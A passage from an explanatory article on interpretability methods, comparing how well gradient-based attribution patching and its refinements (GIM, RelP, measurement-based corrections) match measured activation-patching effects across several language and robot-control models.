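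In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM was worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.71 per cent, against 18.07 for the plain gradient. Much of this may be because GIM estimates what happens when several components change together, while the measurements changed them one at a time. The choice of heads also matters. Another comparison on Pythia-410M wasn't limited to the five most influential heads, and there GIM reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. AtP\* reduced it to 2.9 per cent, but the comparison replaced the heads' outputs, so it didn't test AtP\*'s fix for queries and keys where that fix applies directly.

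*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules for transformers also treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and halve the contributions at multiplicative gates. The method requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

They tested the method on 100 pairs of name-swap prompts and eight models. For the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects rose from 0.006 with the plain gradient to 0.956 with the new method. This is a large improvement, although a correlation does not reflect errors of scale. The test also covers only one task, and because the method holds attention weights constant, it misses any influence that works by redirecting attention. Edin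 and colleagues object to an earlier method for that reason.

### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses measured errors to correct the formula's estimates, rather than improving the formula itself. Suppose the measured effects of most neurons in a layer exceed their estimates by about 0.02, and those of a few neurons by 0.5. Measuring a small, representative sample reveals the typical error of 0.02, and adding it to the unmeasured estimates improves most of them. The method uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, replacing those estimates with the measured effects.

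With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the same time only on measuring the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues used the typical error of the largest estimates to correct the others. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so the gain is in the accuracy of the smaller effects, which helps when adding up many small contributions.

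The method can also correct for errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads on a set of calibration prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average estimate on new prompts. For factual statements, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent on two Qwen models, without measurements on the new prompts. But on the name task, it increased the error of one model's averages by 52 per cent. They attribute this to measuring each head mainly on the calibration prompts where its estimate was large. A head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others.

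### Why the error depends on the prompt

The error in a component's gradient estimate depends on the prompts, because both $\delta$ and $H$ do. The second prompt determines $\delta$. For $a^2$ at $a = 1$, doubling $\delta$ from 1 to 2 doubles the gradient estimate from 2 to 4, but the error grows from 1 to 4. The first prompt determines where the replacement starts and how the later layers respond to it. An attention head may be on the flat part of its curve in one sentence and the steep part in another, so the estimates for the same change in a key can have very different errors.

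Zhang and Wang found that the median error depended on both the replacement and the model. On GPT-2's name task, it was 13.2 per cent when they replaced activations with zero and 4.9 per cent when they used activations from another prompt. On Pythia-410M, zero gave the lower error, at 9.4 per cent against 13.3 per cent for the other prompt. A replacement that works well with one model may therefore not work well with another.

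Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found an even sharper contrast between two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions by using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming absent objects, or deleting the text. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured the change in the error of the predicted movement. The correlation between the gradient estimates and the measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which was not significant (p = 0.49).

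Reversed directions produced the clearest failures in π0.5. In four layers, the gradient predicted that restoring the activations would change the error by between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured changes were between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not significant, so they don't fully explain the low correlation.

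Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers after a replacement. The models differ in several other respects, and both ran at their released numerical precision, which may have added rounding errors to the gradients. The study therefore doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that good agreement on one model doesn't justify skipping the measurements on another.

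### What carries over to input words

A word's embedding is the first activation in the network, so the error formula also applies to words. If $a$ is the embedding of "Mary" and $a+\delta$ the embedding of "John", the measured effect is an occlusion score with "John" as the replacement, and the gradient estimate is gradient × input with "John" as the baseline. However, the size of the error for words may differ from its size for later activations.

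Errors are likely to be larger for words than for attention heads, because replacing an embedding changes all the information that enters at a position, while a head contributes only part of the information there. The closest internal equivalent to an embedding is the residual stream, the running total of earlier layers' outputs at each position. When Zhang and Wang replaced the residual stream, the median error was 42 per cent for GPT-2 and 45 per cent for Pythia-410M, about ten times as large as for single heads. A change to an embedding also passes through every layer of the network. In GPT-2, the curvature changed fastest along the path for replacements in the first layer, so a correction based on one point is less reliable there. Gemma 2 2B showed no such trend.

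Gradient estimates can agree much better with measured effects when the change is smaller. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment on eight solutions to school mathematics problems, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The experiment scaled down one token's internal state at one layer and compared the resulting fall in the answer's log probability with the fall predicted by the gradient. At the median, the two agreed to within about 10 per cent. This is encouraging for estimates of what a token contributes, but the experiment kept only the quarter of cases with the largest effects, and a median doesn't show how bad the worst estimates were. Scaling a state towards zero also differs from exchanging one word for another.

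There is less reason to use gradient estimates for words than for neuron activations, because occlusion takes only one extra run per word, while measuring all the neuron activations of a large model takes billions. For a short prompt, a user can replace every word and measure the effects. For a long one, they can rank the words by gradient, then measure the highest-ranked words and a random sample of the rest.
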